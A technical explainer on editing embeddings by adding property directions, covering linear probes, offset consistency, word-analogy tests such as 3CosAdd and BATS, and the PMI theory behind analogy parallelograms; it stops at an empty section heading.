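# Editing embeddings by adding property directions: when vector arithmetic works and why it often fails

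## What a property direction is and what editing with it requires

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a trained machine-learning model uses to represent an input such as a word, a sentence, a photograph or a patch of land. Similar inputs usually get similar vectors. Many properties of an input vary along a straight or nearly straight line in the space of these vectors. This suggests that we can make a noun plural, a face older or a place wetter by adding to its embedding a vector that represents the change. In the standard example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Such edits sometimes work but often fail, and much of the confusion about them comes from not distinguishing between reading a property from an embedding and changing it there.

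Embeddings vary widely in size. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) defines an Earth embedding as a vector for one location in one period. The Earth embeddings from AlphaEarth, a Google model of the land surface, have 64 coordinates. A language model computes in layers and produces a vector at each layer for each piece of text. These vectors are also embeddings and can have several thousand coordinates.

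### Offsets, cosines and probes

A property direction is a vector along which a property supposedly varies. The most obvious candidate is the offset between two items, which is found by subtracting one item's embedding from the other's, coordinate by coordinate. If a dry field has the embedding (3, 1) and a wet field has (5, 2), the offset from dry to wet is (2, 1).

An offset has a length as well as a direction. Cosine similarity compares directions only:

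$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{p \cdot q}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Without the division, long vectors would score high merely for being long, which Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives as the reason for using the cosine. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

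How much a given cosine means depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64. When the number of dimensions d is large, the average is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) uses this formula to set a chance level for AlphaEarth. With d = 64 the formula gives 0.10, but the paper prints 0.125, which is 1/√64, the root-mean-square cosine and not the average absolute cosine. In 4,000 dimensions the average is about 0.013, so a cosine of 0.1, which would be negligible in the plane, is far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

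A linear probe is a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates, with weights trained to predict a property. The weights form a vector w, and the score for an embedding x is w·x plus a constant. For a graded property such as rainfall, the score is the prediction; for a yes-or-no property, the prediction depends on whether the score passes a threshold. Since w has as many entries as x, it can be added to x to try to edit the property. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that methods for steering language models, which add a vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text, often use a probe's weights this way. But training adjusts the weights only to make the score accurate, and does not constrain what else changes in x when w is added.

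### Three conditions on the embedding

The claim that a model represents a property linearly can mean at least three things, which *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes. For language models, this claim is called the linear representation hypothesis.

The least demanding claim about a property direction is that a linear probe can read the property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make this claim precise in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They fix a model, a location inside it, a property and a distribution of inputs, then ask whether some set of weights predicts the property with an average error below a stated tolerance. They argue that if a claim leaves any of these unspecified, it is too vague to be false.

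A stricter condition concerns offsets. A matched pair is two items that differ in one property and agree in all others, for instance two places alike in terrain, vegetation and everything else except that one is wetter. The property has a common direction if the offsets of all its matched pairs are parallel:

$$\phi(z') - \phi(z) = \alpha v$$

Here φ(z) and φ(z′) are the embeddings of the pair, v is the same vector for every pair, and α may vary from pair to pair. Suppose the dry-to-wet offset is (1, 0) in a desert and (3, 0) in a forest. The direction is the same, but the edit has to be three times as large in the forest. The formula also allows α to change sign, in which case adding v would make one place wetter and another drier, so editing requires α to stay positive. Sonthalia and colleagues measure how well this condition holds by setting one matched pair aside, averaging the offsets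 of the others, and taking the cosine between that average and the offset they set aside. They repeat this for every pair and average the cosines. For a chance level, they do the same with offsets between randomly drawn items.

Additive structure is a stronger condition still, because the offsets must be equal in length as well as direction. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) calls such embeddings decomposable and defines them as sums with one vector per property value. It proves that embeddings have this form exactly when the difference between any two of them does not depend on what the two items share. Its small example combines three colours and two objects into six phrases, such as "a blue bike" and "a green house". If the six embeddings are additive, the step from red bike to blue bike equals the step from red house to blue house. *Compositional Generalization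 Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) counts n·k vectors for the n^k combinations of k properties with n values each, so with six properties of ten values each, sixty vectors account for a million embeddings. The paper also notes that a model need not have this structure even if probes can read every property.

Equal offsets are parallel, so additive structure implies a common direction. A probe can use that direction to read a yes-or-no property as long as the direction is not a linear combination of the directions in which everything else varies. If wetness and greenness both ran along the same line, for example, the embedding would record only their sum, and no weights could separate them.

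### Four tests of an edit

The conditions describe a space of embeddings, and edits must be tested separately. The simplest edit is a targeted shift, x + s·d, where d is a property direction and s is the strength. Its target change is how far the intended property moves, and its collateral change is how far everything else moves. These measures don't mean much alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call the corresponding scores completeness and selectivity, and point out that an edit that does nothing is perfectly selective. They combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is close to zero whenever either score is.

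An edited vector is usually not the embedding of any actual thing, so these changes have to be measured indirectly. Rahman and colleagues use nearest-neighbour lookup, which replaces the edited vector with the closest embedding of a real place. They then compare that place's rainfall, elevation and other properties with those of the original place. In a language model, the rest of the network can compute its output from the edited vector. Sadeghi and Becker measure collateral change in such models by how much the edit shifts next-word probabilities after neutral sentences. Because a stronger edit changes both the target property and everything else more, they compare directions at strengths that cause the same collateral change.

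Running the rest of the network on the edited vector also tests whether the later layers use the property. A probe tests only whether the property can be decoded from the vector, and Lee and colleagues treat these as separate claims. If the later layers do not depend on a direction, an edit along it changes the vector but not the output.

A direction transfers if it has the same effect on a different set of items from the one it was found on. For example, a wetness direction found in Iowa transfers to Arizona if it has the same effect there. Two edits combine if each works alone and both still work when applied together. Adding both vectors may not produce both changes, although the order in which they are added doesn't affect the sum.

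All four tests use a random direction of the same length as the baseline. A large enough push in any direction changes something, and a lookup always returns a real place, often one with different rainfall. If random pushes raise the target as much as the chosen direction does, the choice of direction contributed nothing to the increase.

### Wetness and greenness: three candidate directions

Take an imaginary model that embeds places in two coordinates, and let places differ only in wetness a and greenness b, with zero as the average of each. The embedding is

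$$x = a\,u + b\,v, \qquad u = (1, 0), \quad v = (0.6, 0.8)$$

or, coordinate by coordinate, x = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b). It is additive by construction, and all three conditions hold.

To read wetness, a probe has to remove the 0.6b that greenness contributes to the first coordinate. It can do this by subtracting three quarters of the second coordinate, which equals 0.8b. So w = (1, −0.75), and w·x = a exactly for every place. Adding w to an embedding raises wetness by w·w = 1 + 0.5625 = 1.5625. Greenness, which is the second coordinate divided by 0.8, falls by 0.75/0.8 = 0.9375. Although the probe reads wetness exactly, adding w lowers greenness by 0.6 units for every unit of wetness it adds.

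The weight of −0.75 sits on a coordinate that wetness does not affect, and serves only to cancel greenness. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, another picks up the heartbeat alone, and the best decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, with weights (1, −1). The second sensor gets a large weight despite picking up no brain signal, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate the signal's source could cut in the wrong place. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) calls the unwanted component the distractor and shows that the best weights are perpendicular to it, so the distractor largely determines the probe's direction. In the example, w·v = 0,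 so w has to rotate whenever v does, while rotating u changes only the length or sign of w.

One remedy is to skip the probe and subtract the average embedding of dry places from that of wet places. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for image networks that reduces to this difference when the labels are yes or no. In the paper's toy data, the distractor varies independently of the property, so it averages out and the true direction remains. Wetness and greenness, however, are correlated. Suppose both have unit variance, their correlation is 0.5, and greenness is on average a linear function of wetness. If wet places then exceed dry ones by 1 in average wetness, they also exceed them by 0.5 in average greenness, and the difference between the average embeddings points along u + 0.5v = (1.3, 0.4). Adding that vector raises wetness by 1 and greenness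 by 0.5. This may suit someone who wants a plausible result, because wetter places are typically greener, but it doesn't suit someone who wants to hold the vegetation fixed.

Only adding u changes wetness without changing greenness. We could find u from one matched pair, because two places with equal greenness whose wetness differs by 1 have the offset (1, 0). We could also find it by regressing each coordinate on wetness and greenness together, if we had labels for both. Outside toy examples, exact matches are rare, and nobody has labels for everything that varies.

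Uselis and colleagues study a further condition, that the directions of different properties be perpendicular. Here u and v have a cosine of 0.6, so they are not perpendicular, but u is still a clean edit. If v were (0, 1), they would be perpendicular and w would equal u, so the probe could be used for editing. The difference between averages would still include half a unit of greenness because of the correlation.

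Among all pushes of a given length, one along the probe direction w raises w·x the most. A push of length 1 raises wetness by 1.25 along w and by 1 along u, while a random push is as likely to lower wetness as to raise it. An evaluation that uses the same probe and measures only the change in the target property will therefore rank the probe direction first. This ranking is misleading because it ignores changes to other properties, which matter when edits are combined. The greenness probe is (0, 1.25), and adding it raises greenness by 1.5625 but lowers wetness by 0.9375. Adding both probe vectors therefore raises each property by only 0.625, whereas adding u and v raises each by exactly 1.

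### A perfect probe without a common direction

So far a right direction existed, and the difficulty was to find it. Now give the embedding a third coordinate equal to a·b:

$$x = (a + 0.6b,\; 0.8b,\; ab)$$

The probe (1, −0.75, 0) still reads wetness exactly for every embedding. But raising wetness by 1 now raises the third coordinate by b, so the offset of a matched pair is (1, 0, b). This offset is (1, 0, 0) at b = 0 and (1, 0, 2) at b = 2. The cosine between these two offsets is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so matched pairs have no common wetness direction.

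Adding the offset that is exact at b = 0 to the embedding of a place with average wetness and a greenness of 2 moves it from (1.2, 1.6, 0) to (2.2, 1.6, 0). The probe's score rises from 0 to 1, as intended. However, a real place with a = 1 and b = 2 has the embedding (2.2, 1.6, 2), and no place has the edited vector as its embedding. If a real place exists for every combination of the two properties, nearest-neighbour lookup returns one with a wetness of about 0.09 and a greenness of about 2.5. That place is hardly wetter than the original and a good deal greener, even though the edit succeeded completely by the probe's score.

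At the average place, where a and b are both 0, each single edit is exact, but the two edits combined are not. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises wetness by 1, and adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) raises greenness by 1. Adding both gives (1.6, 0.8, 0), but the place with both changes is at (1.6, 0.8, 1).

Being able to read a property perfectly therefore doesn't guarantee that it can be edited cleanly or by adding the same vector everywhere. In this example, the direction (1, 0, b) would work, but it changes from point to point, and choosing it requires knowing the greenness first.

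## Word analogies: what the king and queen test measures

The best-known evidence that adding an offset can edit an embedding comes from word analogies. *Parallelograms revisited*, by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, traces the idea to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that simple analogies work like parallelograms. If the offset from "man" to "woman" equals the offset from "king" to "queen", the four words form the corners of a parallelogram, and any three determine the fourth.

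Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, made the parallelogram a standard test. They trained word vectors either to predict a word from the words around it or to predict the surrounding words from the word itself. Both methods are now known as word2vec, and neither trains on analogies. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", they computed king − man + woman and searched the vocabulary for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result, excluding the three words in the question.

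Call the known pair a and a\* (man and woman), the start word b (king) and the target b\* (queen). The rule, which later papers call 3CosAdd, is

$$\text{answer} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x \,\notin\, \{a,\, a^*,\, b\}} \cos(x,\; b + a^* - a)$$

This is a targeted shift followed by nearest-neighbour lookup. Because the offset comes from one pair and the start word from another, a right answer looks like evidence of transfer. But the test also excludes a, a\* and b from the lookup results. If the edited vector is closer to "king" than to any other word, an ordinary lookup returns "king" and we learn that the edit failed. With the exclusion, the lookup can't return "king", so we can't detect this failure.

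The test set of Mikolov and colleagues, usually called the Google test set, has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, in fourteen categories. Each question joins two word pairs from the same category. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for example, yields about 2,500 questions. An answer is correct only if it matches the target word exactly, so synonyms count as mistakes.

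### Letting the input words compete

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the Google questions on word2vec embeddings with and without the exclusion. Without it, the nearest word was the start word b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%, so at most 2% of the answers were right. The failure is less extreme in some embeddings. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, used a popular set of vectors trained on Google News, and accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when they lifted the exclusion. In one of their examples, the answer to "man is to king as woman is to what?" was then "king".

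Once the start word is excluded, the nearest remaining word may be the target for reasons unrelated to the offset. For example, "bananas" is probably close to "banana" before we add anything. Linzen tested this with baselines that omit or reverse part of the formula. For plurals, returning the start word's nearest neighbour gave an accuracy of 0.70. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the plural, still gave 0.45. High accuracy on plurals therefore shows that singular and plural forms are neighbours, but it is little evidence that a plural direction exists.

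Plurals are the worst case. Averaged over the fourteen categories, the full rule scored 0.60 in the same embedding, against roughly 0.24 for the nearest neighbour alone and 0.31 for a baseline that adds a\* without subtracting a. So about half of the accuracy depends on the complete offset. The margin over the baselines is a better guide to whether offsets are consistent than the accuracy itself. Of three embeddings trained with different amounts of surrounding text, the one with the lowest accuracy (0.53) had the largest margin over both baselines.

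Linzen also reversed the questions, and accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. A reversed question uses the same offset with its sign changed, so accuracy would have stayed the same if the test measured only how consistent the offsets are. For American cities, accuracy fell from 0.69 (city to state) to 0.17 (state to city). Some of that drop occurs because many cities share a state, and the offsets from two of them to that state can't be equal. A state-to-city question also has several defensible answers, only one of which counts. But country and capital match one to one, and accuracy on the common capitals still fell from 0.90 to 0.53. Across categories, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which doesn't use the offset.

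### Forty relations instead of fourteen

The Google test set is also narrow. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, point out that two of its categories both ask about countries and capitals, and that these two supply 57% of the questions about meaning. They built a replacement, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS, with 99,200 questions on forty relations of fifty word pairs each. Ten relations come from each of four types:

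- inflection, or forms of the same word (student, students)
- derivation, or new words made with prefixes and suffixes (able, unable)
- encyclopedic relations, or facts about the world (Athens, Greece)
- lexicographic relations, or relations of meaning such as synonymy (sofa, couch)

GloVe, a method that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other, is the usual example of how much harder BATS is. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, and Lee and colleagues both compare an accuracy of 75% on the Google questions with one of under 30% on BATS, but the two figures come from separately trained models. Gladkova and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running both tests on a single GloVe model, and found a larger drop, from 80.4% to 28.5%.

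The average combines very different results for different relations. In another of their embeddings, built from word counts, accuracy was 77% for countries and capitals and zero for animals and their shelters (fox, den). Lee and colleagues take the fall in GloVe's accuracy as a sign that a claim of linearity holds only for a particular model, test set and relation. The lookup may also explain some of the fall, since closeness between the two words helps less with a pair like "fox" and "den".

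Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by how similar the target was to the start word and found that accuracy fell as similarity fell. They also tested the prefix "re-", whose meaning is about as regular as any in English, by adding offsets from ten different verb pairs to "marry" and looking for "remarry". Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" gave the right answer. The offset from "tell" to "retell" gave "betrothed", the one from "acquire" to "reacquire" gave "fiancée", and most of the rest gave "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" is the same in all ten questions, so it can't explain why most offsets failed to transfer. Rogers and colleagues argue that the offsets themselves must differ.

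Another objection to analogy tests is that many analogies have no single right answer. A person might complete "trout is to river as lion is to what?" with "den", "savanna" or "zoo". Peterson, Chen and Griffiths collected people's completions of such analogies and found that the parallelogram predicted the most popular answer fairly well, but a rule based only on word similarity generally predicted the full spread of answers better. The objection is much weaker for grammatical relations, since "walk" has only one past tense.

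### Why the start word wins

The most useful analysis of the test is a short piece of algebra by Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*. Write the two offsets as o_a = a\* − a and o_b = b\* − b. Leaving aside the division by vector lengths, the target's score is the dot product of the edited vector b + o_a with b\*. Since b\* = b + o_b, this splits into three terms:

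$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* \;=\; b\cdot b^* \;+\; o_a\cdot o_b \;+\; o_a\cdot b$$

The term b·b\* is the similarity within the pair, for example between "king" and "queen". o_a·o_b is the similarity between the two offsets, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The remaining term, o_a·b, doesn't involve the target, so it is the same for every candidate word and doesn't affect which one scores highest.

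Fournier and colleagues used the Google News vectors to average each term over the questions in each BATS relation. The similarity within pairs was large and positive, while the similarity between offsets was always positive but almost always smaller. This explains the odd results on plurals, because although subtracting the offset flips the sign of the middle term, the target still ranks first if b·b\* exceeds the dot product of b with other words by enough.

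The algebra also gives the exact condition for an edit to get away from its start word. If all word vectors have length 1, the target scores higher than the start word when

$$o_a \cdot o_b \;>\; 1 - b\cdot b^*$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition holds exactly when the cosine between them is above 0.5, which means an angle below 60 degrees. Suppose "king" and "queen" have a cosine of 0.7. Each offset then has a squared length of 0.6, and the right-hand side is 0.3. If the cosine between the offsets is 0.3, the left-hand side is only 0.18, so the lookup returns "king".

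Most actual offsets do not meet this threshold. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was 0.295 (an angle of about 73 degrees) for inflection and below 0.2 for the other three types.

Researchers disagree about why the start word comes out nearest. Rogers and colleagues suggested that the offset is too small to move the vector anywhere. Fournier and colleagues reply that an offset is about as long as a word vector, and that if o_b is long enough to reach from b to b\*, then o_a, which has a similar length, should be too. The condition above supports Fournier and colleagues, because it depends on the angle between equally long offsets and not on their length. The edit moves the vector a long way, but mostly in directions that don't lead to the target, and the vector ends up with no word nearby and the start word as the least distant.

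### From France to Beijing

These results don't prove that relations lack a direction, because the test could miss a direction that is too weak to determine the lookup's result. Checking for one requires comparing the offsets themselves, and Fournier and colleagues propose two scores for doing so.

The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation, taken over all pairs of offsets. For N offsets there are N(N − 1)/2 such pairs, so

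$$\text{concentration} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(o_i,\, o_j)$$

The score equals 1 if the arrows between the members of each pair are all positive multiples of one vector. But it can be fairly high without any link between the members of a pair. The names of countries tend to occur in similar sentences and so have similar vectors, as do the names of capitals. If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, every arrow from the first region to the second points roughly the same way, whichever country and capital it joins.

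An artificial example in two dimensions shows that the offsets from countries to their capitals can be similar and still give the wrong capital when averaged. Put France at (1, 1), China at (1, 2), Paris at (6, 2) and Beijing at (6, 1). The true offsets, from France to Paris and from China to Beijing, are (5, 1) and (5, −1), with a cosine of 0.92. The mismatched offsets, from France to Beijing and from China to Paris, are both (5, 0), so their cosine is 1. The average of the two true offsets is also (5, 0), so adding it to France gives Beijing instead of Paris.

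Fournier and colleagues therefore compare true offsets with shuffled ones. They keep the start words of a relation and randomly reassign the end words so that no true pair survives. They then recompute the cosines between offsets. The pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine between true offsets exceeds one between shuffled offsets, averaged over fifty shuffles. (It is the area under the ROC curve of a classifier that separates the two sets by a threshold on the cosine.) A score of 1 means that true offsets are always more parallel than shuffled ones, and 0.5 is chance.

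For the Google News word2vec vectors on BATS, Fournier and colleagues report the following averages.

| Relation type | Accuracy, input words excluded | Accuracy, all words allowed | Offset concentration, true pairs | Offset concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.686 | 0.099 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
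| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection is the clear success. The cosine is higher for true pairs than for shuffled ones 85% of the time, so these vectors contain something like a plural direction and a past-tense direction, beyond the fact that nouns, plurals and verbs occupy different regions. Critics who conclude from 3CosAdd's failings that the regularities are an illusion are wrong about inflection.

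The encyclopedic relations are closer to the France and Beijing example. Shuffling their pairs reduces their concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170, and their consistency is not far above chance. Derivation has a lower concentration but a clearly higher consistency, yet the ordinary analogy test ranks the encyclopedic relations above it.

(The encyclopedic accuracy doesn't fall when all words are allowed. The likely reason is one that Rogers and colleagues noticed: in a question such as "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the right answer is an input word, and the exclusion rules it out.)

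The choice of measure also changes which embedding looks best. Numberbatch, an embedding made from text and a hand-built database of facts, scores 0.360 on inflection in the ordinary test, compared with 0.686 for word2vec. But its pairing consistency is 0.924, the highest of the six embeddings that Fournier and colleagues compared.

### A direction that is real and still too weak

Pairing consistency measures how reliably true offsets are more parallel than false ones, and it can be high even when all of the cosines are low, as is the case here. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the parallelism as weak, with offsets closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but still above the level of unmatched pairs. There are several competing explanations for why training on text produces even this much regularity. For editing an embedding, the pairing consistency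 of 0.851 is evidence that a direction exists, while the 0.099 shows how rarely adding the offset from one pair to another word's vector leads to the right word.

Averaging many offsets is an obvious improvement, because whatever is peculiar to each pair tends to cancel. If a relation has fifty pairs and the average cosine between their offsets is 0.295, the average of 49 normalised offsets has a cosine of about 0.53 with the one left out. That is much higher than 0.295 but only just above the 0.5 needed to beat the start word. The average has to exclude the tested pair. Fournier and colleagues show that even fifty offsets with no similarity to one another would have a cosine of about 0.14 with their own mean, because each is part of it.

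*Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced this kind of averaging and another method, LRCos. LRCos trains a classifier on examples such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", then looks for a word that is both classified as female and close to "king". In the BATS experiments of Rogers and colleagues, it was far more accurate than 3CosAdd, and it was just as accurate when the input words were allowed as answers as when they were excluded. So the information that 3CosAdd misses is often present in the vectors.

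But LRCos searches among existing words and never moves a vector, so its success doesn't show that adding a direction would work. It also needs the targets to form a recognisable class, which synonyms, for example, do not.

### Doctors, nurses and the exclusion rule

Excluding the input words from the possible answers has had consequences outside the technical literature, because researchers used analogies to show that embeddings contain social stereotypes. The best-known paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), gives "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype. Nissim and colleagues object that in the usual implementation "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" can't return "doctor", since "doctor" is one of the input words. The program has to return a different word, which then looks like evidence of bias.

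Rerunning the famous queries with 3CosAdd gave different answers depending on whether the query's own words were excluded from the results. With the exclusion, the doctor query returned "gynecologist" for man and woman and "nurse" for he and she, and the programmer query returned "homemaker". Without it, the answers were "doctor", "doctor" and "computer programmer". The 2016 paper also introduced a scoring rule that compares the directions of offsets. In practice, this rule also prevents a query from returning the word it started with, because a word has no offset from itself and so scores zero.

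I would not take the unrestricted answers as evidence that embeddings are unbiased, and neither do Nissim and colleagues, who say plainly that embeddings encode human biases. An unrestricted lookup returns the start word for most questions of any kind, so the answer "doctor" here is about as informative as the answer "king" to the king and queen question. Removing the exclusion therefore leaves the query nearly as uninformative as it was before.

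Researchers can also choose which results to report, which makes the problem worse. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of bias. The program had run the query backwards and had produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Manzini and colleagues fixed the error in later versions, but they had found examples that fitted their hypothesis in the output of the opposite query. According to Nissim and colleagues, an unrestricted search would have returned the start word ahead of the reported answer in five of six examples in the second version.

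### Analogy tests on newer embeddings

Researchers still use the test despite these criticisms. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) ran BATS on eleven embedding models, including classical word vectors and embeddings taken from large language models, and found that two of the large language model embeddings, ADA and PaLM, outperformed the classical ones. The comparison covers several solving methods, including averaged offsets and LRCos, and always excludes the three input words. Higher accuracy under that rule may come from more parallel offsets or from related words being closer neighbours. Linzen's baselines or a pairing consistency score would help distinguish these explanations.

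Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) argue in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that analogy test sets like BATS are too easy to reveal much about reasoning. Given "try" and "trying", anyone can turn the invented verb "zoop" into "zooping" without knowing what it means. That is a fair criticism of the sets as tests of reasoning, but the easiness is almost an advantage for studying property directions, because if a constant offset works anywhere, it should work for a change this regular.

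*[b] = [d]* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of test explicitly. It looks for the same arithmetic in models trained on recorded speech, where adding the offset from the sound "t" to the sound "d" should turn "p" into "b". Its main results use the item-based test, which checks whether the edited vector matches the target sound. It compares offsets directly only as a secondary analysis because pairs are scarce, although it acknowledges that this measure is more robust. Languages have far fewer sounds than words, and on one of its two speech collections the direct comparison would have left 36 analogies instead of 236.

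## Why word statistics produce parallelograms, and when they do not

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from how often words occur near one another, so the weak but real directions for plurals and past tenses must come from those frequencies. If the frequencies have a certain form, the parallelogram follows by algebra. Relations whose frequencies lack this form produce offsets that don't match.

### A table of word pairs

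Suppose "ski" and "snow" each make up one word in 1,000. If they were scattered independently, one in a million pairs of neighbouring words would be "ski" and "snow". If the actual share is one in 100,000, the pair is ten times as common as chance predicts. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of this ratio:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here P(i, j) is the probability that a random pair of neighbouring words is i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the words' individual frequencies. "Ski" and "snow" have a PMI of log 10, or about 2.3. Independent words have a PMI of zero, and words that occur together less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI. PMI is least reliable for rare pairs, whose scores tend to be inflated, as *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) notes.

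Now imagine a table of PMI values with a row and a column for every word. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, explains how the embedding methods relate to it. Word2vec learns two vectors per word, w for the word itself and c for the word as a neighbour of others, and users normally keep only w. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the training of its most common version reaches its optimum when

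$$w_i \cdot c_j = \mathrm{PMI}(i,j) - \log k$$

where k is the number of random words that the method contrasts with each real neighbour. GloVe fits log P(i, j) in the same way, with an adjustable constant for each word. Both methods therefore approximately factor a large table into two much narrower ones.

The approximation is rough, because the table has more than 100,000 rows and the vectors have only 100 to 1,000 coordinates. Fournier and Dunbar trained word2vec with settings chosen to keep it close to plain factorisation, then compared each word's vector with the one predicted from its row of PMI values. The average correlation was 0.643, so a theory of the PMI table only partly explains word vectors.

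The compression keeps the table's strongest patterns. In a symmetric table, each pattern is an eigenvector that assigns a number v(i) to each word i. The pattern contributes λ·v(i)·v(j) to the entry for words i and j, where λ is its strength, and the whole table is the sum of these contributions. An embedding with K coordinates keeps the K strongest patterns, and word i's coordinate for each one is √λ·v(i). *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses this description for word2vec, with a table that is close to PMI when the ratios are close to 1.

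### From attributes to a parallelogram

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the parallelogram from two assumptions. One is that a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, each written as +1 or −1, and that every combination of attributes is a word. The other is that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of its other attributes. The ratio inside the PMI is then a product with one factor per attribute:

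$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)} = \prod_{k=1}^{d} f_k(\alpha_i^k, \alpha_j^k)$$

where α_i^k is the value of attribute k for word i. In the simplest version, both values of each attribute are equally common. The factor is then 1 + s_k if the two words agree on attribute k and 1 − s_k if they differ, where s_k is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the attribute affects context.

If royalty has a strength of 0.5 and gender a strength of 0.2, "king" and "queen" occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts, because they agree on royalty and differ on gender. "Man" and "queen" differ on both, so they occur together 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as often as chance predicts.

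The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The product α_i^k·α_j^k is 1 when the words agree and −1 when they differ, so

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \delta + \sum_{k} \gamma_k\, \alpha_i^k \alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

with δ the same for every pair of words. Apart from δ, this is the dot product of two vectors of the form

$$W_i = (\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,\alpha_i^1,\; \dots,\; \sqrt{\gamma_d}\,\alpha_i^d)$$

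In the example, "man" is at (−0.74, −0.45), "woman" at (−0.74, 0.45), "king" at (0.74, −0.45) and "queen" at (0.74, 0.45). The offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are both (0, 0.90), so the analogy holds exactly.

If one value of an attribute is more common than the other, the formula gains a few terms, but the embeddings are still affine in the attributes. That is, each embedding is a constant vector plus or minus a fixed vector for each attribute. This additive structure holds whatever the strengths are. Eight attributes give 256 words, but nine coordinates are enough to reproduce their PMI table exactly.

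An embedding with too few coordinates loses the weaker attributes, so a relation can fail because it has little effect on which words appear nearby. For example, an embedding that keeps the royalty pattern but not the gender pattern gives "king" and "queen" the same vector, and the offset from "man" to "woman" is zero.

### What the logarithm prevents

Factoring the raw ratios instead of their logarithms gives worse analogies. For two attributes with values a₁, a₂ for one word and b₁, b₂ for the other, the ratio expands to

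$$(1 + s_1 a_1 b_1)(1 + s_2 a_2 b_2) = 1 + s_1 a_1 b_1 + s_2 a_2 b_2 + s_1 s_2 (a_1 a_2)(b_1 b_2)$$

The last term adds a coordinate for the product of the two attributes. It equals +0.32 for "man" and "queen" and −0.32 for "woman" and "king" (0.32 is the square root of 0.5 × 0.2). In that coordinate, king − man + woman is −0.95, while "queen" is +0.32. The edited vector is therefore 1.26 from "queen" but only 1.10 from "king", so an unrestricted lookup returns "king".

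The product pattern has a strength proportional to 0.1, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 for the single attributes. An embedding that keeps only the three strongest patterns (the constant one, royalty and gender) therefore omits it and solves the analogy exactly. Adding a fourth coordinate includes the product pattern and makes the answer inexact. With many attributes of unequal strength, no cut-off works for all of them, because the product of two strong attributes can be stronger than a weak single attribute. Taking logarithms removes the product patterns. On Wikipedia counts, Korchinski and colleagues found that factoring the logarithms was more accurate than factoring the ratios, and that accuracy levelled off as they added coordinates.

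### Deleting the pairs from the text

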